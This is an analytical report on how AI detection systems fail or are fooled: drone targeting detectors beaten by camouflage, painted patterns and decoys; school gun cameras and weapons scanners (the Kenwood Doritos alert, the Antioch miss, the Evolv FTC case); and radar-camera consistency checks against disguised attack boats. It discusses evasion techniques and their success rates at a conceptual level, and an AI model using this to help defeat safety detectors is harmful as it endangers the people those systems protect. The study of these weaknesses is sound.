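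A targeting detector can also be too tolerant of changes in appearance. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a detector trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Military and civilian trucks have similar shapes and share the roads that Ukrainian drones patrol. Colour and markings help distinguish them, so a detector that ignored paint completely would miss fewer striped army trucks but might also label more civilian trucks as military.

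Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) reports that people still fly most battlefield drones remotely, and predicts that deceptive tactics will spread as software takes over more of the work.

### Decoys

A decoy has to attract attention, so the deceiver wants the detector to work. Armies have used inflatable tanks since the Second World War, and some modern versions also imitate the heat or radar signature of the real vehicle. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete, but the report doesn't mention any missile hitting one.

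The best-known claim of success is that wooden copies of American rocket launchers drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted them. The Washington Post reported this in August 2022, citing Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine had an interest in making the claim. Nothing in the account suggests that software chose the targets, so it is mainly evidence of how well decoys fool people.

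An automated detector might do better or worse than those drone crews. CSIS credits Ukrainian software with countering decoys that deceive the human eye. This could be true of crude decoys if the training pictures include enough of them, correctly labeled. A flat outline should also be easy to recognize as fake from a second angle. A full-size replica is harder to recognize because any visible difference from the real vehicle may be too small for a drone's camera to record.

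### Comparing the three kinds of spoofing

| Method | Cost to the deceiver | Knowledge needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding with a computed pattern | Cheap to print, but needs skilled preparation | The detector, or close substitutes for it | Measured in experiments, mostly frame by frame and often on old detectors |
| Hiding with paint, tyres or a box | Low | A rough idea of what the detector has learned | Photographs, expert opinion and one second-hand trial |
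| Disguise | Low if a harmless vehicle can do the job, otherwise high | What harmless traffic looks like | Little measurement in the field |
| Decoys | From a few tins of paint to a full-size replica | What the real target looks like | Claims of success against people, with little public data on software |

The most thoroughly tested method also requires the most knowledge of the detector. Zhu and colleagues had the exact detector in their laboratory, while a Russian crew painting zebra stripes on its truck needs only to guess that the drone's training pictures contain few of them. The guess may be wrong, but trying it takes only a few hours and some paint.

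Disguising an object with a computed pattern is harder than hiding it with one, because the detector must assign a particular wrong label, not just a low score. The pattern Reifschneider put on boat hulls never produced a harmless label. Using a real fishing boat or civilian truck avoids this problem because the detector's label is then correct.

Better training should help most against paint, tyres and somersaults, where the real object is still visible but the detector fails to recognise it. It helps less against a realistic decoy, because a detector that has learned the exact shape of a rocket launcher is more likely to label a good wooden copy as one.

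## How gun detectors and weapons scanners have performed in use

Most of the public evidence on these products comes from American schools, and the best-known failures there involved no spoofing. Harmless items set off alarms, including a bag of crisps, a clarinet and thousands of laptops. In the deadliest case, a student opened fire in a school cafeteria, and the detector's manufacturer said the gun was never in view of a camera running the software.

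### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software was analysing the school's camera feeds.

Baltimore County Public Schools published most of the times below. The Baltimore Banner reported further details from an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The rest come from a court complaint the students filed a year later, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

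- 7:04 p.m.: The software raised an alert, with a confidence of 90% according to the complaint. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at an image and approved the alert, which went to five school employees and ten members of the county police.
- 7:05 to 7:06: The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant reviewed the alert, recognised a bag of crisps and cancelled it. The system sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.
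- 7:17: The school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct.
- 7:21: The police sent officers to the school, according to the complaint.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, made the four students kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun, and about three minutes later they noticed the Doritos bag in a bin, according to PC Gamer.

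The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general thought that zooming in on a phone screen could make a user miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, she had received no training on Omnilert, and she wrote to the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, but that doubt had disappeared by the time the first patrol car arrived.

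The officers may have been able to correct the mistake themselves. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students told Kelleher that the officers all had photographs of Allen holding the bag. The students allege that the officers did not look at the photographs before drawing their guns.

### The bag or the hand

News headlines attributed the false detection to the bag, while an Omnilert spokesman attributed it to the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. His comments appeared in an early Banner story that FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, reposted. The spokesman said the image still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it was not one, but Allen, who had seen the picture, said it "looked like a bag of chips."

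The inspector general concluded that the alert was "based on the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and that the software had not detected the bag as a threat. Investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the student's fingers, at an angle, near the hip.

Both explanations could be partly right. To test them, someone would have to run the software on altered copies of the footage, with the bag removed or the hand turned. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. The inspector general's explanation fits the finding by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues that posture can cause false detections, but it is still only a plausible interpretation of one image.

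Whichever cue mattered more, this was a recognition error, because the images in the alert showed enough for three officials to identify the bag within two minutes. Omnilert's monitoring team approved the same alert, which was a second recognition error unless the team's job was only to pass on anything that might be a gun.

Allen and his friends are Black, and people complained to the inspector general that the software targeted students of colour. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. But a detector that never receives a person's race can still raise more false alarms about one group, for example if few of the hands in its training pictures had dark skin. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would test for bias better than describing the software's inputs. Allen's grandfather also asked about the principal's decision, rather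 than the detector, when he questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

### What the alert figures mean

The inspector general also reported that Omnilert's software had sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. The students' lawyers make a stronger claim in their complaint, which cites the inspector general for a finding that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*.

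The two statements are not equivalent. Some alerts may have correctly identified guns that posed no threat, such as a police officer's sidearm, so fewer than 99% of the labels could be false. Staff may also have called the police about harmless objects, so the remaining 1% can't be treated as a count of real guns. A breakdown of the alerts by object would show how often the software was right.

The lawyer Lon Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). That would be about 4,400 a year, which is consistent with "thousands" since 2023. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, it would be one false alert per camera every 26 months. A central security office can manage a dozen pictures a day. These numbers support the vendors' description of the detector as a filter, provided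 that a cancelled alert has no further effect.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and others on 17 November 2026. They claim unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. Under such an order, the schools could use the detector again. Much of the case concerns what people did after the software made its mistake.

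### A clarinet in Florida

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, a ZeroEyes detector labelled a student's clarinet as a gun. The company's analysts apparently missed the mistake, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown while police responded (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*).

The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". This suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, so posture may have misled both the software and the analyst. It was still a look-alike false alarm, since nobody has suggested that the student was trying to fool a camera. If the picture was clear enough to show a clarinet, the software and the analyst both made a recognition error. If it was too blurred to tell a clarinet from a gun, the problem was an information gap.

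The Oviedo clarinet case is stronger evidence than the Kenwood case against the argument that human reviewers filter out false alarms. At Kenwood, in Baltimore County, the district's reviewers correctly dismissed the alert, but the principal missed their verdict. The reviewer in Oviedo seems to have let the false alarm through.

### A gun that the software did not see

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's detector was active in the school but raised no alarm when he drew the gun.

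Omnilert has slightly changed its explanation. It first told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that "the gun was not visible to the camera" and that no vision-based system could have detected it. It later told Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*) that cameras were present but that the weapon was not brandished in view of those "running visual gun detection". By this second account, a camera without the software could have recorded the gun. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection for all eligible cameras where feasible.

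If either account is right, Antioch was a failure of coverage, because no image of the gun reached the detector. Better training would not help, as with an information gap, but a coverage failure is easier to fix because a school can move a camera or turn the software on. Some gaps would remain, since a school cannot put cameras in restrooms, where the student had been shortly before the shooting, and ordinary cameras cannot detect a gun inside a bag.

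Even a successful detection might have come too late for the first victims. Undark reports that it supposedly takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to sending officers. At Kenwood, the district's review took a minute or two, and police arrived about two minutes after dispatch. An alert in the cafeteria could have helped people elsewhere in the building lock their doors, but the shooting would have ended before any officers sent by the system arrived. David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen one "where there was a lack of notification".

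A student who was grazed in the arm by a bullet has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, the suit quotes marketing claims of "unparalleled reliability" and of detecting a weapon "before a shot is fired". Omnilert's chief executive had said that the software did not fail to recognise the gun. That may be a good defence of the software, but it doesn't support the claim about detecting a weapon before a shot, which holds only if the gun is visible to a camera before someone fires it.

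### Scanners at the door

Unlike cameras, walk-through scanners can find a weapon inside a bag. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old in March 2026 after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in the student's backpack. The scanners' main drawback is false alarms. The city of Baltimore, whose schools are separate from the county's, has released some of the clearest figures on them.

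The city's school system uses Evolv scanners in 27 high schools, at a cost of more than $5 million. Officials told the city council that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on about 30% of them, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all the alerts come from items such as laptops, cans and drink containers.

That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 155 at each school. At that rate, there would be roughly 750,000 alerts over a 180-day school year. The schools found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing.

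If guards ignored the scanners and thoroughly searched 30% of students at random, they would find about 30% of the weapons. The scanners are worth having only if they catch a much larger share than that, or if they deter students in a way that random searches would not. The share the scanners catch cannot be calculated from the Baltimore figures, because one BB gun is too little data.

The school system's chief of staff said the scanners seem to work as a deterrent, since they find few weapons. But they would also find few if students rarely brought weapons even before the scanners were installed, or if the scanners were missing them. The schools could distinguish these explanations by sending testers through with weapons and searching a random sample of students who had not set off an alert.

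When a scanner flags a laptop as a possible weapon, the alert is a recognition error if the two have different electromagnetic signatures. If their signatures match, the alert reflects an information gap, because the signature alone can't distinguish them. Some schools deal with these alerts by changing what goes through the scanner. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their Chromebook laptops above their heads as they pass through, so that staff can see what is triggering the sensors.

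A false alarm also does much less harm at a scanner than at a camera. A student usually has to open a bag, whereas a mistaken camera alert can bring armed police. A 30% alert rate would be absurd for a camera but may be tolerable at a door, though it takes up staff and students' time every morning.

### The action against Evolv

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of deceiving customers about how reliably its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. One of its examples was the 2022 stabbing in Utica, New York, where a student had carried a knife through the scanners in a backpack. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

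Of the 65 districts that received the offer, five asked to cancel. Mansfield, a Texas district that kept its scanners, called them effective "for identifying weapons of concern", according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Evolv sued over false advertising claims for its AI-aided weapons detection system*. The low number of cancellations could reflect satisfaction among the customers who know the product best, but a district seldom learns of a weapon that its scanner missed unless somebody uses it, and a district that cancels must find and pay for a replacement. Utica, which learned of a miss in this way, went back to traditional metal detectors.

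Traditional detectors also depend on people using them properly and on other entrances staying closed. In April 2024, a student at a Dallas school walked through metal detectors and later shot a classmate. School police blamed human error for the lapse. A year later, another student at the same school shot four people after a classmate let him in through a locked side door.

The commission's action concerned advertising, so the settlement restricts what Evolv may claim but does not set a minimum detection rate. Evolv can still sell a scanner that misses many knives if it describes the scanner honestly.

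| Case | Outcome | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood (Omnilert cameras) | Alert on a student holding crisps; police came after staff had cancelled it | Recognition error, followed by a missed cancellation |
| Oviedo (ZeroEyes cameras) | Lockdown over a clarinet | Probably a recognition error by both software and reviewer |
| Antioch (Omnilert cameras) | No alert before or during a shooting | Lack of coverage, by the company's account |
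| Utica (Evolv scanners) | No effective warning of a knife in a backpack | Recognition error or information gap, depending on the knife's signature |
| Baltimore city (Evolv scanners) | Alerts on about 30% of entries | Recognition errors, information gaps or both |

### The price of sensitivity

Omnilert considers a missed gun worse than a false alert, so it can defend a low share of correct alerts as a deliberate choice and cancelled alerts as a sign that the system works. After the Kenwood case, Baltimore County's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. A county councilman who had demanded a review said officials showed him examples in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement gives no details of them.

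The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). In 2025 Omnilert said that the system had "operated as designed", but after the lawsuit it apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

The defence justifies the choice of threshold, since it is reasonable for a school to review a dozen harmless pictures a day to avoid missing one gun. But each false alert also carries a small chance that somebody acts on it by mistake, and these chances add up. If one cancelled alert in 4,000 led to an armed response, as Kenwood's did, Baltimore County would have about one such response a year at Engel's figure of 12 false alerts a day.

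The order in which people learn of an alert affects that chance. At Kenwood, ten members of the police and several school employees received the alert before the district's reviewers had judged it. Early notice saves a minute or two if the gun is real, which could matter in a shooting as fast as the one at Antioch. But after a false alarm, everyone who received the alert must also see the cancellation. Under district policy, staff outside the security office received alerts only "for awareness", but the principal still called the police.

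### Figures that nobody publishes

No federal agency tracks the use of AI weapons detection in schools, and the companies publish little about accuracy. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fake ones. The Seminole County school district, which includes the Oviedo school, pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription and declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

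News reports are a poor guide to how often gun detectors and weapons scanners make errors. They cover false alerts that bring police to a school, but almost never those that staff cancel in a minute. Misses are even harder to count, since most leave no record. Even a complete list of incidents would not give an error rate without the number of entries or hours of video screened.

Independent trials could fill some of these gaps, but there are few. The criminologist Beidi Dong, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in real use. The paper found little or no empirical evidence that such systems had prevented shootings in places like schools. Shootings are rare at any one school, so any preventive effect would be hard to detect.

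### Terms for buyers and regulators

Many schools may soon have less choice about buying these products. Blad reports that lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island have proposed requiring weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools, and the Georgia bill has passed one chamber. Jacobs reports that in several states where ZeroEyes has registered lobbyists, lawmakers have passed purchasing rules that in effect make it the only approved vendor. Baltimore city bought its Evolv scanners without competing bids. Without competition, a vendor has less reason to prove that its detector is better than others.

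A buyer should therefore insist on a test before signing, run by someone other than the vendor on the school's own cameras or at its own doors. The test should include real or realistic weapons and harmless objects that people hold or carry like weapons, such as phones, instruments and snack packets. It also needs many trials. If a detector catches 59 weapons out of 59 in varied, independent trials, the buyer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% under those conditions. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 out of 299, so a vendor's demonstration of five detections without a miss is very weak evidence.

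The operator of a system in use should publish its miss rate from continuing tests together with its false-alarm rate at the same sensitivity setting, because either figure alone is easy to improve at the expense of the other. The operator should also publish the number of entries or hours of video. An attacker would not learn much from an overall miss rate. Vendors may object that publishing misses would help attackers, which is a fair reason to withhold which weapons or camera positions caused them, but a regulator could hold those details in confidence.

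Antioch suggests that the contract should separately require a list of which cameras run the detection software and which entrances and rooms they cover, so that the school board knows what it has bought. That list should stay confidential.

The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts, send them through Omnilert's app instead of by text message so that everyone sees the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations. At Kenwood, though, the cancellation had already gone to everyone who received the alert, so a better format may not be enough. A cancelled alert should show its new status whenever someone opens the original link or picture. Police dispatchers should also check with the district's reviewers before sending officers to a forwarded alert. The inspector general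 noted that the district loses control over notifications once the police are involved, so the police department would have to agree to that check in advance.

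## Whether motion, other sensors or inferred intent help

Better alert procedures give a detector no new information. Developers have tried to supply some by measuring how an object moves, adding a second kind of sensor, and inferring people's intent from their behavior. RAND's researchers tested no combination of sensors, but Reifschneider tested one in simulation in the November 2026 study of disguised uncrewed boats.

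### Boats that look harmless

Houthi forces have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with uncrewed boats, some of them fishing boats like those that work the same coast every day. Some of the attacking boats have carried dummies, which can make them look crewed. At 40 knots (74 km/h), such a boat covers five nautical miles (9.3 km) in under eight minutes. Small boats do not have to carry a transponder that broadcasts their name and type, so a port often has only radar and cameras to identify them.

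Reifschneider began with computed patches, pasted digitally onto the hulls of attack boats in photographs. Patches computed with full knowledge of the detector hid the boat in 18% of attempts against one detector and 23% against another. Patches computed on a related detector did about as well, at 18–29%, but those computed on a detector of a different design worked in only 5–8% of attempts. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images, so the smaller differences mean little.

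None of 420 attempts made an attack boat register as a fishing boat or pleasure craft. This matters because a presence check, which raises an alarm when radar shows something the camera does not, would catch a hidden boat but not a mislabelled one.

The zero result offers limited reassurance because the 420 attempts reused a few dozen images and one method of making patches. Reifschneider cites an earlier experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which a similar method changed the label "car" to "bus" in more than 90% of trials. Boats may be harder to relabel because they are smaller in the picture, or the detectors may have responded differently because their training data included so few attack boats.

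An attacker with a real fishing boat does not need a patch. For the rest of the study, Reifschneider therefore assumed that the camera had given the disguised boat a harmless label. Reifschneider did not run any pictures of disguised boats through the detectors. The assumption is safe for a real fishing boat but less certain for an attack boat dressed up as a yacht.

### Comparing the label with the motion

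The defence is a consistency check, which tests whether one sensor's label (here the camera's) fits another sensor's measurements (here the radar's). An attacker can repaint a boat's hull, but can give it the radar track of a harmless boat only by steering it like one.

Reifschneider used two checks. The speed check compares the boat's speed with a limit for its type. The closing-rate check does the same for the rate at which the boat's distance to the protected site is shrinking. For a boat moving at speed *v*, at an angle *θ* to the straight line between it and the site,

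closing rate = *v* cos *θ*.

For pleasure craft, the limits are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. They come from recorded traffic, and about 95% of the harmless pleasure craft used to set each limit stayed under it.

Suppose the camera labels a boat a pleasure craft, and radar shows it heading straight for a fuel dock at 18 knots from four nautical miles away. It would reach the dock in about 13 minutes. The speed check raises no alarm, because 18 knots is below the 21.9-knot limit. On a direct course *θ* is zero, so the closing rate is also 18 knots, and the closing-rate check flags the boat. Motorboats often travel at 18 knots, but few head straight for a fuel dock at that speed. Another pleasure craft doing 18 knots along the coast, at 60 degrees to the line to the dock, closes at only 9 knots and passes both checks.

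### How many attacks the checks caught

No public recordings of real attacks exist, so Reifschneider built artificial ones. Each started as the recorded track of a harmless boat, taken from a week of ship-transponder reports off the US coast. At a chosen distance from the site, a simulated attack run replaced the rest of the track. These are the results for boats labelled as pleasure craft that began their run within four nautical miles:

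| Simulated run | Flagged by speed check | Flagged by closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Direct, 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Direct, 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Direct, 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| Curving, 20 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Curving, 30 knots | 99% | 27% |

Most of the flags counted in the low figures are false alarms. For instance, when the speed check flagged a boat on a 15-knot run, it had usually also flagged the harmless boat whose track the simulation used.

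The camera's label added little for pleasure craft. When Reifschneider gave every type of vessel the same limits, the closing-rate check still caught 91% of the 15-knot runs and 90% of the 20-knot runs. Nearly all the benefit came from measuring motion towards the site, which a port could do without a camera. The label seemed to matter more for sailing boats, where detection fell from nine out of nine runs to none under the shared limits, but those nine runs came from only five recorded trips.

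More elaborate statistical models of normal motion did worse than the two simple limits. The best of these models caught about 80% of direct runs at 15 to 20 knots.

Together, the two checks flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels in traffic that Reifschneider had set aside for testing. They flagged 12.3% of pleasure craft, and this figure matters more because a fast attack boat would most plausibly pose as one. If 100 pleasure craft came near a port each day, the checks would raise about 12 false alarms a day, or 4,500 a year. That rate might be low enough for the port to point a second camera at each flagged boat, but it is too high for the port to fire on them.

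### Slower and less direct approaches

An attacker who knows about the checks can stay under both limits by approaching slowly or by following a curved path that keeps the closing rate down, though both take longer. From six nautical miles out, a boat that stays below the closing-rate limit needs at least 31 minutes to arrive, compared with 17 minutes for a direct run at 20 knots. In the simulations, a curved run that began 12 nautical miles out took 70 minutes, and the checks flagged one of 30 such boats.

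The delay increases the attacker's risk because a patrol boat's crew or a lookout has longer to become curious. But if nobody does, the port gets no more warning of a slow attack than of a fast one.

The checks can also flag a boat too late. When a boat on a curved path turned straight for the site near the end, the closing-rate check flagged 93% of the runs that began within four nautical miles, but the median warning was only half a minute. For runs that began 12 nautical miles out, it was about six seconds. Direct runs that began within one nautical mile left no useful warning either.

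An attacker in a fishing boat could also approach at a fishing boat's usual speed, so that the boat's motion matched its label. Motion checks rule out some ways of attacking, which narrows the information gap but does not close it.

The percentages are weak predictions of what would happen in a harbour. The transponder tracks leave out boats that do not transmit, and they lack the noise and lost contacts of real radar. The simulated boats changed speed instantly and never weaved. Reifschneider also assumed that the software always matched each camera detection to the right radar track, which is hard when boats crowd together. Reifschneider reasonably presents the results as a guide to which defences are worth testing at sea.

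### When one camera supplies both label and motion

The idea of checking a label against motion comes from *That Person Moves Like A Car*, a paper on self-driving cars by Man, Muller and colleagues. Their system, PercepGuard, tracks the rectangle that a detector draws around an object from frame to frame. A small network classifies the object using only the rectangle's shape and movement, and the system raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. If a pattern makes the detector label the car in front as a person, the rectangle is still wide and stays in the middle of the picture while both cars travel at motorway speed, which fits a car rather than a person.

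PercepGuard caught nearly all attacks by people who did not know about it, and raised false alarms in about 5% of ordinary cases. In road tests that showed the patterns on a screen or with a projector, it caught 43 of 45 attacks. Its weakness is that the rectangles come from the same camera as the label, so attackers can manipulate both. When attackers designed their patches to do this, PercepGuard caught 86% of those that changed the label, and only 42% when the attackers could alter most of the picture.

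*FlyTrap* (2025) describes a more damaging test, on drones that use a camera to follow a person. A computed pattern on an umbrella made the drone's software misjudge where the person was and come closer. PercepGuard raised the alarm in 61% of cases when the pattern was designed without regard to PercepGuard, but in only 3% when the pattern also produced a plausible track.

The FlyTrap team tried the same approach against a second check, VOGUES, which also looks at how a person's body is posed. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) had found in *VOGUES* that evading it took patterns 30 times stronger than earlier attacks needed. In the FlyTrap tests, VOGUES flagged 89% of basic attacks and 52% of adapted ones, but it flagged people holding ordinary umbrellas more often than the adapted attacks, in 66% of cases. These tests may be unfair to VOGUES, since the FlyTrap team had to rebuild part of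 it and adapt it to a different kind of tracking software.

A consistency check also tests for only one kind of error. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that leaves an object's label unchanged but slightly shifts its bounding boxes, so the car mispredicts where another vehicle is going. PercepGuard, one such check, detected the attack in 4 of 400 scenes.

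Taking motion from radar, as Reifschneider proposes, is an improvement because a pattern on the hull cannot change how fast the boat approaches the dock.

### Fooling several sensors together

Man and colleagues tested a version of PercepGuard that also used the car's own speed and its speed relative to the other object, both measured by separate sensors. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label without setting off the alarm. In simulated driving, attackers who controlled only the camera succeeded 0.6% of the time. The rate was 1.9% for those who controlled the camera and laser sensor, 13.3% for the camera and speed sensor, and 24.8% for all three.

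That last figure is about twice the success rate against the camera-only version, although the two tests used different driving footage. Extra inputs can hurt a trained network, though not the best possible classifier, and each one gives an attacker who controls it something more to manipulate. Man and colleagues reply, probably rightly, that controlling three sensors at once would be extremely difficult on a real road.

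Using two sensors may also give less protection than expected if the software relies mostly on one of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined five programs that merge camera and radar data. In the two that detect objects, strongly blurring the camera image cut accuracy by about 25%, even though the radar data were untouched. Deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by only about 3%. A third program estimates distance, which is what radar measures best, but blurring the image still made its errors five times as large.

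Programs of this kind commonly look for objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of those objects. At a port, such a program might discard the radar echo of a boat that a patch had hidden from the camera, which is the evidence a presence check needs. Zhou and colleagues blurred whole images and did not attempt a subtle deception, so their results show how the programs weigh the sensors, not how well a clever attack would work. They recommend an explicit check for disagreement between the sensors.

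The choice of second sensor matters too. A thermal camera and an ordinary one both record the surface of a person or vehicle, so one garment can fool both, and Dela Cruz and colleagues list several attacks that do. They suggest treating disagreement between the cameras as a warning sign, which should help against a pattern printed only for visible light, but less against clothing designed to fool both cameras.

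In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied an attacker who makes two sensors agree on an object that isn't there. They added a false car or pedestrian at matching positions in the camera image and laser data of 400 street scenes, and the software detected it in 85.5% of them. Agreement between sensors therefore doesn't prove that an object exists, but the result is weak evidence of how easy the attack would be. They used objects taken from real recordings, which a good detector ought to find, and edited the data instead of building the equipment. A real attacker would have to deceive both sensors within a fraction of a second of each other while the car was moving.

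Some home alarms detect movement through the way a person's body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real equipment in which a panel of electronically controlled reflectors reproduced these disturbances from recordings of real activities. In one test, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings gave the intended label to 58% of the fakes, compared with 20% expected by chance.

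The attackers did not need to know how the classifier worked, because they imitated the event rather than exploiting a weakness in the software. Kortz and colleagues point out that a good enough copy would deceive even a perfect classifier, as the bound on the lowest possible error also implies. However, the panel was a decoy that made an empty room seem occupied, which could waste a guard's time. The researchers assumed that nobody was really moving in the room and that the attacker could put the panel there.

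These results support the view that extra signals help when they are hard to fake, and they show that the difficulty depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker might need only some electronics to make radar show a boat that isn't there. But making a real boat loaded with explosives move like a pleasure boat means giving up the speed that makes it dangerous.

### Recognising violence on video

A boat racing towards a fuel dock gives some evidence of what its operator intends. Security camera software looks for similar evidence in people's behaviour, and recent versions use vision-language models. Most tests measure whether the software can detect a fight in progress, which is easier than predicting one.

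*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on real clips. Each model described the clips, and a second program chose the label that best followed from each description. On clips that showed either a fight or ordinary activity, accuracy was 82% to 86%, depending on the model. The systems labelled 8.5% to 24.5% of the harmless clips as fights. If a school checked one clip a minute from each camera, even the lowest rate would produce about five false alarms an hour per camera.

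Blurring people's faces raised the false-alarm rate of all four models, by 2 to 10.5 percentage points, although faces should matter little in judging whether people are fighting. The models may have relied partly on faces, or the unfamiliar look of the blur may itself have caused errors. Benschop and colleagues concluded that such models were promising for simple tasks such as fight detection but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without human control.

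A guard who knows that a fight is happening still needs to know whom to stop. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 2,683 short clips, most of which showed real aggression, using multiple-choice questions about what had happened, who had done it and to whom. The best model answered 47% correctly, compared with 83.5% for 34 human volunteers, who answered only 170 questions between them.

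The models averaged 44% on questions about a single fact and 27% on questions about the whole event. They also labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as the aggressor. The researchers then asked four of the better models whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate, a question on which guessing would score 50%. Most of the four were right about 78–90% of the aggressive clips but only about 60% or fewer of the harmless ones.

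People could answer the questions from the same clips, so these are recognition errors. Better models should reduce them, and models stronger than those tested are already available. However, neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the errors. A model with 72 billion parameters scored 41%, against 37% for a related model with 7 billion, and one model did worse in the version trained to reason at length (39%) than in the ordinary version (47%). Baker and colleagues had more success with instructions that made the models work out each person's role before answering, which helped five of the six models they tried and raised the best score to 51%.

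A model's explanation of a scene may make its verdict more convincing to a guard without making it more accurate. A model that has mistaken the victim for the attacker can explain that verdict as fluently as a correct one.

### Signs that people can act

Few of these tests include anyone who is pretending. Football is an exception, because players sometimes throw themselves to the ground to win a free kick. *CAS-FD* (2026) describes an earlier system by Al-Theiabat and Aljarrah that had to distinguish these dives from real fouls. The system recognised all 13 dives in its test but labelled 4 of the 12 real fouls as dives.

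So software can sometimes detect acting, but it also wrongly labels some people as acting. Twenty-five clips are far too few to estimate well how often it does either. A dive is also an unusually easy pretence to check, because a camera with a clear view can show whether one player hit the other. A man who walks calmly through a school gate with a gun in his bag produces no such physical event to look for.

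Some developers look for early signs of trouble. Aparicio Borjas, Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, built a detector for pushing, which often comes before more serious violence. It uses the body's lean and the angles between shoulders and hips. Its precision was 72% on real surveillance footage taken from a high, steep angle, so more than a quarter of its alerts were wrong. That share would be higher in an ordinary street, where pushing is rarer.

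There is even less evidence on warnings given before any violence starts. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of early violence detection, uses all 15 test videos of abuse, arrest, assault or fighting in a standard surveillance collection. Some of its analyses also use a second collection with 137 violent videos.

A program that infers hostile intent from a person's pace, posture or gaze measures only those outward signs. More data would improve its estimates but would not let it measure intent directly. An attacker who knows or guesses the signs can try to suppress them, and a pupil who is late for an exam may show several. Gun detection that uses body posture has the same limit.

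Inferring intent could catch some attackers whom an object detector would miss, because a frightened attacker may be unable to look relaxed and many attackers will never have heard of the software. That does not justify treating the result as knowledge of what someone intends, particularly when current models misjudge so many harmless clips.

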